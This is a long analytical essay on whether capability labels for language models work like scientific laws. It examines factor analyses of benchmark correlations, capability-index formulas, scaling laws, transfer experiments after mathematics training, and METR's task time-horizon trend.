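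The square of a test's loading on the general factor, g, is the share of the test's variance that g accounts for. Ilić and Gignac's loadings on g averaged 0.81 and their squares averaged 0.656, so g accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. In people, g usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent.

Many studies of AI models use a related method, principal component analysis, whose first component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. The percentage of variance it accounts for can sound more impressive than it is. If four tests all have correlations of 0.5 with one another, the first component accounts for (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4, or 62.5 per cent, of the variance. That figure restates the correlations and adds no evidence that they have a single cause. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies factor analysis to language models, treating models as respondents and tasks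 as test items, and describes this analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive.

### How many factors there are

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Their analysis covered few models and fitted the data poorly by the usual measures. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found one large component and two small ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported a single factor, while Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argued that the general factor is weakening as models specialize.

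| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82 per cent in all; the largest 33 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66 per cent |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | First component, nearly 80 per cent; first three, about 97 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Single factor, 75 per cent |
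| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90 per cent |

The *ADELE technical blog* cites the conflict between finding three factors and finding one as a sign that these studies do not meet the conditions for factor analysis, which include a broad enough range of tests. The choice of tests clearly affects which factors appear. Burnell's team included several direct tests of next-token prediction, and these formed the language-modelling factor. However, their three factors were positively correlated with one another, between 0.22 and 0.51, so there could still be a general factor above them.

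In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) suspected that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. An ordinary factor analysis of 19 tests from a public leaderboard gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance. When Kearns included size in the analysis as a separate influence, two factors appeared instead, accounting for 41 and 36 per cent. Subtracting the effect of size from each test lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation but not all of it.

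Differences in release date have a similar effect, because models released years apart differ on almost any test. The research organization Epoch AI gives this caution about its own correlations. When Krakauer removed the trend in release dates, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. There is much less evidence that the factor is weakening. On four tests, the share was 92 per cent among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64 per cent among four models from late 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to settle the question.

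Krakauer also subtracted the general component and found that seven of the ten pairs of tests then had negative correlations, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. Arithmetic alone would produce this average, so it need not reflect a trade-off between abilities. The five tests have almost equal weights in the general component, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, and their correlations must then average about −1/4. The two strongly positive correlations, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions and between GSM8K and short programming tasks, are more informative. However, the first fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between one group of models and the next.

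Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component and a second that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on the second, such as Anthropic's Claude models, do relatively well on tasks that require acting over many steps and relatively badly on vision and mathematics.

The more strongly a general factor predicts benchmark scores, the less it matters whether we call a model good at reasoning or good at coding. Kearns argues that if a mathematics benchmark correlates no more strongly with other mathematics benchmarks than with a geography quiz, we have no evidence for a separate mathematical ability. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so the categories carry some information, but not much.

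### The formula behind capability indices

Developers drop old benchmarks once most models ace them, so models from different years have often taken different tests. A capability index puts them on one scale anyway. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for instance, draws on 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using a formula similar to those with which examiners compare people who sat different papers:

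P = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

P is the expected score, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope a determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 0.5. With a = 1, a model with C = 2 scores σ(1) = 0.73 on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and σ(−1) = 0.27 on one of difficulty 3. With a = 3, the same model would score 0.95 and 0.05 on these benchmarks.

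Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They concede that the assumption behind describing a model by one number is "of course not the case", but they used one number to see how well the simplest version would work.

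The formula makes a stronger claim than a positive correlation does. If one model has a higher C than another, it should score higher on every benchmark with a positive slope. The formula also gives an exact relation between any two benchmarks. Turning a score into log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), gives a(C − D). Solving this for C on the first benchmark and substituting the result into the same equation for the second gives

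ln(P₂/(1 − P₂)) = (a₂/a₁) ln(P₁/(1 − P₁)) + a₂(D₁ − D₂)

In the example with both slopes equal to 1, a score of 0.73 on the easier benchmark has log-odds of 1. The last term is 1 − 3 = −2, so the log-odds on the harder benchmark are −1, which corresponds to a score of 0.27.

This equation no longer contains C. It is a law relating scores to scores, and "capability" was only a convenient intermediate step in deriving it. One could remove temperature in the same way from the relation between the readings of a mercury thermometer and an electrical one. Physicists keep temperature because it also appears in laws about other things, such as pV = NkT. To be comparable, C would need to be connected to something besides the benchmarks that define it. Ho and colleagues propose a connection to the length of the tasks that models can complete.

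The scale's intervals are also less firmly established than those of a temperature scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, as they do for IQ. Replacing the logistic curve with a different rising curve could keep the models in the same order but change the size of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 relative to other steps. A claim that capability rose twice as much in one year as in another therefore depends partly on the choice of curve.

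### Observational scaling laws

Ruan and colleagues connected capability with computing power. They took the three main components of the scores as a model's capabilities and compared them with the number of arithmetic operations F used in training. Within each family, meaning models of different sizes built to one recipe, a capability S followed

S ≈ θ log F + ν

where θ and ν are constants for the family. For the first component, the straight line accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation within a family. A weighted sum of the capabilities then gave the log-odds of success on harder tasks, with the same weights for every family.

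This partly loosens the condition that models share their training text, which had limited the relation between loss and scores to one family at a time. On this account, families differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into capabilities. It also links the components to an outside quantity, F, which a developer can set directly, whereas an index has no such link.

Ruan's team fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and compared the predictions with the scores of 30 stronger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, which earlier researchers had classed as emergent. The components predicted the stronger models' scores much better than training operations alone did. The team also published their fitted formulas in May 2024, checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including the largest version of Llama 3.1, and reported that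 the predictions held up well. They had similar success forecasting performance on tasks with many steps, but they tested those forecasts on only two held-out models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.

### How well scores predict other scores

A defender of the correlation can answer doubts about its cause by saying that a law should predict cases nobody has examined. By this standard, the correlation does fairly well. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) assembled a grid of 84 models and 133 benchmarks and found that two components captured its main variation, enough to fill in many missing scores. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) hid half the scores of each system it tested and predicted them from the rest. One of its methods fits straight lines between the log-odds of scores on pairs of benchmarks, the relation that the index formula implies. The typical error was 0.063 on a scale from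 0 to 1, though some benchmarks were harder to predict. The paper counted the same model running in different software as different systems, so the data may have included scores closely related to some of the hidden ones.

Ho and colleagues' formula accounted for 71 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. These figures are weaker evidence because they measure how well the formula matches scores that were used to fit it.

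The generalization therefore supports predictions about new cases much better than Goodman's example of a room full of third sons. If a new model does well on ten benchmarks, we have good reason to expect it to do well on an eleventh. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* acknowledges that the predictions become unreliable for a model whose pattern of scores doesn't closely resemble any other in the grid. A user can check for this before relying on a prediction, so the exception isn't an excuse made up afterwards. But the lack of a close match only indicates that data are missing, and doesn't identify what kind of model would break the pattern or why.

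### A pattern among models and the structure of one model

Cars with powerful engines tend to have good sound systems. The correlation holds among cars now on sale, and it will probably hold next year, because manufacturers put better parts of every kind into expensive cars. But a powerful engine doesn't improve the sound, and fitting new loudspeakers in a cheap car won't make it faster.

AI models share a lot of history of this sort. Krakauer points out that they train on overlapping collections of web text, that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, and that companies optimize for benchmarks they know about. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. These practices could produce strong correlations between scores even if the networks used entirely separate machinery for mathematics and medicine.

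In 2003, the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues pointed out that a factor describing how people differ from one another does not, without further assumptions, describe anything inside one person. Conversely, something inside every individual may not appear as a factor. Every transformer has attention heads, and they are essential to everything it does, but a factor analysis of transformers would not detect them, because a part that all the models share cannot explain why some score higher than others.

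A general factor also doesn't require a general ability. Krakauer cites the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who argued in 1916 that overlap between tests is enough to produce one. Suppose there are 100 small skills, and being good at one makes a model no more likely to be good at another. Each test draws on 60 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will then share about 36 skills, and their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. This is slightly above the average that Burnell's team found. A factor analysis of many such tests would produce a strong general factor, even though the example includes no general ability.

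Krakauer tried to distinguish the two possibilities by checking whether the same tests cluster together in different periods. Stable clusters would suggest a shared mechanism, while shifting clusters would suggest that the pattern depends on which models were on the market. The results were mixed, and each period had only seven or eight models, too few for a firm conclusion. Even stable clusters would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since the companies' habits can be stable too.

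### Training for the test

The most familiar thing that could break the pattern is training aimed at a particular benchmark. Suppose the developer of the model with C = 2 trains it on material so close to the easier benchmark that its score there rises from 0.73 to 0.95. Solving the formula for C now gives 3.94, which predicts a score of 0.72 on the harder benchmark. But if the training taught the model nothing else, it will still score 0.27 there.

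This matters for whether the correlation is a law in Woodward's sense. Raising the computing power within a model family tends to raise scores on many tests, so the relation between computing power and scores holds under at least some interventions. The relation between two scores need not hold under an intervention on one of them. If both scores are effects of a common cause, we should expect it to fail, just as putting new loudspeakers in a car does not improve its engine.

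There are signs that developers push models in different directions. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Ho and colleagues' formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. Burnell's team found a comparable pattern between factors, with models trained to follow instructions scoring higher on reasoning and lower on basic language modelling. Neither result comes from a controlled experiment. A direct test would be to train identical copies of one model for different benchmarks and record how all the other scores changed.

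"They trained for the test" can also become an excuse for any failed prediction. It is a fair explanation only if it accounts for something besides the failure. For instance, if a model has memorized test items, its scores should drop when someone rewrites the questions, and Kearns cites studies in which merely changing the names in arithmetic problems shifted scores drastically. This check is less useful when a developer has trained a model on thousands of new problems in the style of the benchmark, because the model may then do well on rewritten questions and still do no better elsewhere.

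### What a theory would have to derive

The size of the correlations depends on which models exist. If companies had built mostly specialized models, such as one for code and another for medicine, the correlations would be lower and perhaps negative, even though networks would learn in the same way. A theory of networks cannot imply that companies train on similar text or hold back disappointing models, so deriving Ilić and Gignac's average correlation of 0.73 would also require premises about the AI industry. Similarly, Newton's theory implies how a planet moves at a given distance from the sun, but not at which distances there are planets.

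The common cause is a more reasonable target, and a partial derivation is available for models trained on the same text. It combines earlier results on loss and scores that were not originally presented as a reduction. If the perplexity–capability correspondence from *Small-Scale Experiments* holds, such models have the same scores whenever they have the same loss, so each score is a function of the loss. If every score also rises as the loss falls, all the tests rank the models in the same order, and the scores correlate positively. According to the scaling law, the losses differ because some models are larger or have trained on more text.

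The premise that every score rises as the loss falls is false, since Lourie, Hu and Cho found tasks on which scores got worse with scale. The premise might be restricted to tasks on which scores do rise, but someone would then have to identify those tasks in advance. Nobody has derived the other premise from a theory of networks. For models from different families, a theory would also have to yield the constants θ and ν, which Ruan and colleagues estimate for each family.

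Even a complete derivation along these lines would yield only a statement about scores. In the claim "a model that is good at mathematics is good at coding", the labels could be replaced with the names of the benchmarks without losing anything that the evidence supports. The labels would add something only if mathematics and coding were connected within a single network, so that improving one changed the other. Researchers can establish that by training one model on mathematics and then testing its code, but not by comparing hundreds of finished models.

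## Transfer from one trained skill to another

If "reasoning" names one kind of skill, training a model on some reasoning tasks should also make it better at others, and should help less with tasks that nobody calls reasoning. *Transfer* is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. It is the strongest test of a label because researchers choose the training. If training on mathematics alone makes a model better at coding, the two are connected inside that model, whereas a correlation between scores may have some other cause.

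The test is imperfect because training usually changes more than the skill it targets. In Woodward's terms, an intervention on a model's mathematical skill should affect its coding only through that skill, but the model may also learn to write longer answers or to put its final answer where the scoring program reads it. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), for example, a model learned to produce counterexamples to mathematical claims. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems outside its training data, rose from 13 to 55 per cent after the first stage of training. The paper attributes part of that gain to format, since the original model often failed to give its answer in the form the scoring program required.

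### A law of transfer from 2021

The best-known quantitative law comes from Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They trained models to predict Python code in three ways. Some models saw only Python, some first trained on ordinary text, and some first trained on an equal mixture of text and code in other programming languages. For each model with earlier training, they asked how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without it. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that

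D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used in the final training, and N is the number of parameters. The other three are fitted constants.

| Earlier training | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half other code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

Take a model with 40 million parameters that first trained on text and then on 300,000 characters of Python. The formula gives

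D_T = 19,000 × (3 × 10⁵)^0.18 × (4 × 10⁷)^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁸

The text therefore helped as much as about 140 million characters of Python would have, roughly 475 times as much Python as the model saw. The paper's graph for this model shows about 1,000 times, so the formula is off by a factor of about two, a modest error for a fit that covers four orders of magnitude in model size.

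The law holds only when Python is scarce. When Python was plentiful, small models trained first on text ended up worse than models trained on Python from the start. Hernandez and colleagues tested only Python as the target, and they said it was unclear whether other pairs of datasets would follow a power law.

The law's terms are datasets and model sizes, not capability labels, but it has some bearing on the label "coding". If coding were one skill, practice in Java and C should help with Python far more than English text does. The researchers extrapolated to a model the size of GPT-3 and estimated that training on the mixture was worth about 11 times as much Python data as training on text alone when the model had seen no Python, and about 7 times as much when it had seen 300 characters of examples. They had guessed more than ten times and were "a bit surprised".

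Later laws of transfer are also about datasets. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposes a different formula, with a term for the gap that remains however long the earlier training lasts. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) fits a law to the transfer between types of medical scan and uses it to divide a training budget. At one budget, this division gave an average loss of 0.045, compared with 0.080 for one that ignored transfer. Work on deriving such laws includes *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026), which analyses transfer in ridge regression, a far simpler method than a language model, and cites the 2021 law as an empirical finding.

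### Mathematics training and other reasoning

More recent experiments test the labels directly. For *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems by two methods. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and training makes the ones with correct answers more likely. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce solutions written by another model, here the larger Qwen3-32B. The team then tested the trained models on mathematics, on four tests of "other reasoning" and on four "non-reasoning" tests.

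Reinforcement learning raised the score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, from 60.4 to 87.8, and imitation raised it to 85.0. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 42.6 to 57.7 with reinforcement learning and to 55.9 with imitation. But on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, reinforcement learning raised the score from 29.7 to 40.6, while imitation lowered it to 21.9. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, reinforcement learning left the score almost unchanged at 70, while imitation lowered it from 69.2 to 42.3. Huan and colleagues saw a similar difference between the methods in more than 20 publicly available models.

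They think imitation does more damage because it changes more of the model's behaviour. When they asked for a resignation email, the model trained by reinforcement differed noticeably from the original in only 14 token choices. The model trained by imitation differed in 158, many of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in the working for a maths problem.

With reinforcement learning, the four other reasoning tests gained 20.8 points on average and the four non-reasoning tests gained 7.6. (The paper reports an average score of 60.0 for other reasoning after this training, but its four scores average 51.0.) Most of the difference comes from ACPBench, a planning test whose score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, so the result is weaker support for the label "reasoning" than it first appears.

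### The same problems with another base model

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Huan's mathematics problems to train Qwen3-14B-Base, which Huan's team had also trained, and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They measured the untrained Qwen model at 54.3 on ACPBench, where Huan's team had measured 10.7. The two teams must have run or scored the test differently, and that difference probably accounts for most of Huan's large gain on ACPBench. If Cheng's figure is used as the starting point, Huan's average gain on other reasoning tasks falls from 20.8 to 9.9, not far above the 7.6 for non-reasoning tasks.

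The table shows how each kind of mathematics training changed the scores in Cheng's experiment, in percentage points. The two averages follow Huan's division into reasoning and non-reasoning tests.

| Test | Qwen, reinforcement | Gemma, reinforcement | Qwen, imitation | Gemma, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +11.9 | +2.0 | +12.2 | −0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +5.9 | +0.3 | −10.6 | −21.6 |
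| GPQA-Diamond (science) | +4.9 | −2.2 | +13.7 | −5.3 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +11.8 | −4.3 | +7.5 | −19.7 |
| HEAD-QA (medicine) | +0.9 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −4.9 |
| **Average, other reasoning** | +5.9 | −1.7 | +2.7 | −12.9 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | +41.8 | +26.3 | −10.2 | −50.7 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | +13.5 | −8.4 | +16.7 | −9.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −6.6 | −1.2 | −44.2 | −45.4 |
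| HaluEval (spotting false claims) | −6.7 | −1.0 | −35.8 | −61.2 |
| **Average, non-reasoning** | +10.5 | +3.9 | −18.4 | −41.6 |

After reinforcement learning on mathematics, both models gained more on the non-reasoning tests than on the reasoning ones. Each model gained more on CoQA than on any other test, including the mathematics tests. On 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. Gemma's results are weaker evidence because it had improved so little at mathematics that there was not much to transfer.

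Without CoQA, the reasoning tests come out ahead in all four columns, and a defender of the label has a decent reason to exclude it. CoQA's scoring rule compares the model's words with a short reference answer, so a rambling answer scores badly even when it is right. The untrained Qwen model scored only 11.8 on CoQA, and the training may mainly have taught it to answer briefly.

But if answer format is a reason to discount the CoQA result, it has to be considered for the other tests too. HaluEval requires a "Yes" or a "No", so guessing should get about half the questions right. After imitation training both models scored 0.0, almost certainly because they had stopped giving a plain yes or no. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether they could still spot a false claim. Tests labelled as reasoning tend to allow a long working-out before the answer, and many of the others don't, so the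 remaining advantage on the reasoning tests could also come from answer format.

Cheng and colleagues describe a clear case from a test of using software tools. Given a prompt for five facts about axolotls, the original Qwen model made the one correct request to the tool. The model trained on mathematics could evidently still use the tool, since it made the same request, but it failed the question because it then generated a made-up reply from the tool and repeated the request.

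Results differ between studies even for the same base model. Huan's team found that reinforcement learning slightly improved Qwen on IFEval and raised its HaluEval score by 5 points, while Cheng's team found losses of more than 6 points on both. The teams used nearly the same problems and the same general method, so the difference must come from details of the training or testing.

### How much the subject matters

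The subject of the training problems often matters surprisingly little for mathematics scores. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), reinforcement learning on any one of four subjects raised the MATH-500 score of a smaller Qwen model by about 20 points. The subject mattered much more on a test of logic problems, where training on logic raised the score from 21 to 98 per cent and training on mathematics raised it only to 30.

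This fits poorly with the idea of a single reasoning skill, which should transfer in both directions. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a similar split among six subjects. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved with training on other subjects, while performance in logic, simulation and tables improved mainly with training on the same subject. According to the paper, logic, simulation and tables are rarer in pre-training text. If a model has already seen a lot of mathematics in pre-training, almost any further training may be enough to get it to use what it learned. If so, how much a skill benefits from other training depends partly on the pre-training text, which the label "reasoning" doesn't describe.

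*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studies a method in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's judgement of them. Students that practised only on code or science questions generally improved at mathematics. Changing where the teacher came from made more difference than changing the subject of the practice questions.

There is also evidence against a law based on methods instead of subjects, such as the claim by many researchers that imitation memorizes while reinforcement learning generalizes. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that imitation generalizes robustly when the prompts are varied and the examples include their reasoning. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), scores in other subjects can fall early in imitation training and then recover, so a researcher who stops too soon will see only the decline.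 Cheng's results also include an exception, since imitation raised Qwen's GPQA-Diamond score by 13.7 points, compared with 4.9 for reinforcement learning.

### Strategies in place of subjects

The same paper on imitation suggests that procedures may carry over when they apply across subjects like mathematics and coding. Stronger models trained on a toy arithmetic game learned to backtrack, which means abandoning a failed attempt and trying another, and they also did this in other subjects. Weaker models only copied the length of the examples.

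Cheng and colleagues built a mathematical theory around this idea. In their model, an answer has two stages, in which the network first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning favours the strategies that worked on the training problems, and the network applies this preference to new problems in so far as it represents them similarly. In the limiting case that they analyse, the network drops every strategy outside the favoured set and keeps its original preferences among the rest. The chance of picking a strategy that works on a new problem is then

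P(favoured and works) / P(favoured)

where both probabilities belong to the original network.

Suppose the original network picks strategy A 50 per cent of the time on some new task, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent, and that training eliminates C but keeps the ratio of A to B. If only B works on this task, the chance of success rises from 30 per cent to 0.30/0.80, or about 38 per cent. If only C works, it falls from 20 per cent to zero. So training on one set of problems can improve performance on one task and destroy it on another, and the success rates of two networks with different original preferences can move in opposite directions, as those of Qwen and Gemma did.

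This formula is derived from the equations of training, though for a network much simpler than a language model. The derivation assumes that the list of strategies is fixed and that training never changes how the network represents a problem. To forecast transfer with the formula, we would need to know in advance which strategies a task needs and which ones training will favour. Cheng's team identified strategies only afterwards, by having another language model sort the solutions to 240 questions. Qwen used an average of 3.24 strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. On one programming problem, it used three methods in 16 attempts before training and the same method every time after. For transfer itself, Cheng's team claims only a qualitative match with the theory.

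In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) did fix the classes in advance. They collected 2,000 problems in probability and combinatorics. Half of the problems in each topic had solutions by double counting, which counts the same collection in two ways and equates the results. The other half used invariants, quantities that stay the same while other things change. The researchers trained a model by imitation on 450 problems from one of these four groups, then tested it on another group that shared either the method or the topic.

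Training on the same method did better than training on the same topic in all 20 comparisons (five base models, each tested on four groups of problems), by 10.8 points on average. Llama-3-8B, for instance, solved 0.8 per cent of the combinatorics problems with invariants before training, 6.4 per cent after training on combinatorics with double counting, and 25.7 per cent after training on probability with invariants. For the Qwen model, training on the same topic with the other method lowered the score in all four groups. On a second set of 800 problems, with different topics and methods, training on the same method again did better in all 20 comparisons, by 14.3 points on average.

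Format is a less likely explanation here, because each group served equally often as the same-method and the same-topic training set. The wording of the problems doesn't explain the result either, since problems on the same topic resembled each other more than problems with the same method. But Goudarzi and colleagues compared only the problem statements, and the models trained on worked solutions. A language model wrote those solutions and may have used stock phrases or steps for each method. In the second set, the advantage ranged from 15 to 36 points on problems that use the pigeonhole principle (if there are more objects than boxes, some box holds at least two), but only from 1 to 10 points on problems solved by counting the unwanted cases and subtracting them. Many pigeonhole problems have much the same solution, so some of the transfer may come from reusing a short procedure.

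### Poor kinds or a poor taxonomy

These results can be read as showing that "reasoning" is a poor kind. What we learn about one reasoning task gives little guidance about the next, and whether training transfers depends on the base model, the training method and the format of the test. On this reading, there is no law about reasoning to derive. Kim's favourite example of a poor kind was jade. Mineralogists found in the nineteenth century that people had been using the word for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so tests on samples of one are no guide to the other.

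On the other reading, irregular transfer may only mean that researchers have sorted tasks by subject when they should have sorted them by procedure. Jadeite and nephrite are both called jade, but each is a good kind with a stable composition and density. Goudarzi's results support this reading, and so does Cheng's theory, according to which transfer looks erratic to anyone who doesn't know the strategies.

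The two readings agree about "reasoning" but disagree about what should replace it. The second can become unfalsifiable. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on each of six kinds of visual task and tested them on all six. Training on geometry made them slightly worse at tasks that require simulating an algorithm, and the paper's explanation is that geometry probably taught a habit of reading off the answer. That may well be right, but a researcher who looks for a shared or conflicting habit after seeing the scores will nearly always find one. Researchers could also keep narrowing the classes until each contains a single task, leaving only the law that practice on a task improves performance on that task.

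A better taxonomy has to name its classes before training, as Goudarzi's team did, and the classes have to hold for several base models and for reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Nobody has tested Goudarzi's classes with reinforcement learning or with large models. If they hold up in those tests, they would give talk about capabilities something it has lacked so far, a law whose label can't be replaced with the name of a benchmark. "Double counting", for example, covers problems in both probability and combinatorics, so replacing it with a benchmark's name would lose the prediction about new topics. That label is much narrower than "reasoning", and few people who say that a model can reason mean anything so specific.

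## Task length and the time-horizon trend

Researchers can also sort tasks by how long they take people, without deciding which skill each task needs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, does this with its *50% time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR has found that any one model succeeds less often on longer tasks, and that the horizons of successive models have grown roughly exponentially with their release dates. The first finding has the form of a law, but the second is a historical trend, which a theory of networks may not be able to imply.

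### Success and task length in one model

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They collected 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine-learning research. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, and the longest take about 30 hours. For most tasks, the team timed skilled professionals and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts. For each model they fitted the curve

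P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task length and h is the model's horizon. This is the formula behind capability indices, except that ln h replaces the model's capability, ln t replaces the difficulty, and each model, instead of each test, has its own slope β.

On this suite of tasks, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Since σ(x) is 0.8 when x is ln 4,

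β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.58

For a two-hour task the curve then gives

P(success) = σ(0.58 × ln(289/120)) ≈ σ(0.51) ≈ 0.63

or about 63 per cent. Each doubling of the task length reduces the odds of success by about a third. These figures are rough, because, as METR (2026) stressed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this model's horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues called the fit "fairly good". The logarithm of human time accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the variation in the tasks' average success rates. In March 2026 METR compared several curves by how well they predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. The best curve used the same β for every model. This is encouraging for anyone looking for a law, because only the constant h then differs between models.

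The same comparison showed that failing a few very short tasks can raise a model's estimated 50% horizon. The curve implies that a strong model almost never fails such tasks, so the few failures that occasionally occur flatten the whole curve. When METR altered the records of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced ln t with a flexible function of task length, the same for all models. They found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and follows a nearly straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than the single-slope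 curve did on all twelve measures they used. Schaffner expected scientists to derive corrected laws of this sort.

### What human time leaves out

The length of a task depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. Few people have done long tasks under timed conditions. In the enlarged suite METR released in January 2026, 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have only estimated times.

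Tasks of equal length can also differ greatly in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, six attempts at a task would have given the same result only about 3 per cent of the time. The curve therefore describes a collection of tasks and gives little information about the chance of success on any particular one.

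A different set of tasks can give a very different horizon. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. Price should be a decent guide to the hours a job takes, and METR's researcher could not explain the result. Any statement of the law must therefore name the tasks, and replacing "software capability" with "success on METR's suite" loses nothing that the measurements support. However, the horizon is measured in human time, a unit from outside the suite, which capability indices lack.

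In Woodward's terms, human time indicates a task's difficulty but doesn't cause it. If METR hired slower contractors, the measured human time t would rise, but the models would do no worse. Adding steps to a task might well make a model fail more often, but the extra steps would explain the failures, not the extra human time. A derivation would need a bridge principle linking minutes of human work to something a network does.

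*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple candidate. Suppose each minute of human work corresponds to a fixed number of steps, and the model has the same small chance of a fatal mistake at every step. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

This would put the 80% horizon at about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's estimate was 27 minutes. The logistic curve tends to underestimate 80% horizons, but METR found that reasonable alternatives at most doubled them for recent models, so the estimate would still fall well short of 93 minutes. GPT-5's consistent successes and failures also suggest that a constant rate of random failure isn't the whole explanation. Some tasks seem to require something that a model either has or lacks.

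### Growth across models

Kwa and colleagues described the second regularity by plotting each leading model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's January 2026 table gives shorter doubling times for more recent periods.

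| Models released | Suite | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Since 2023 | January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times |

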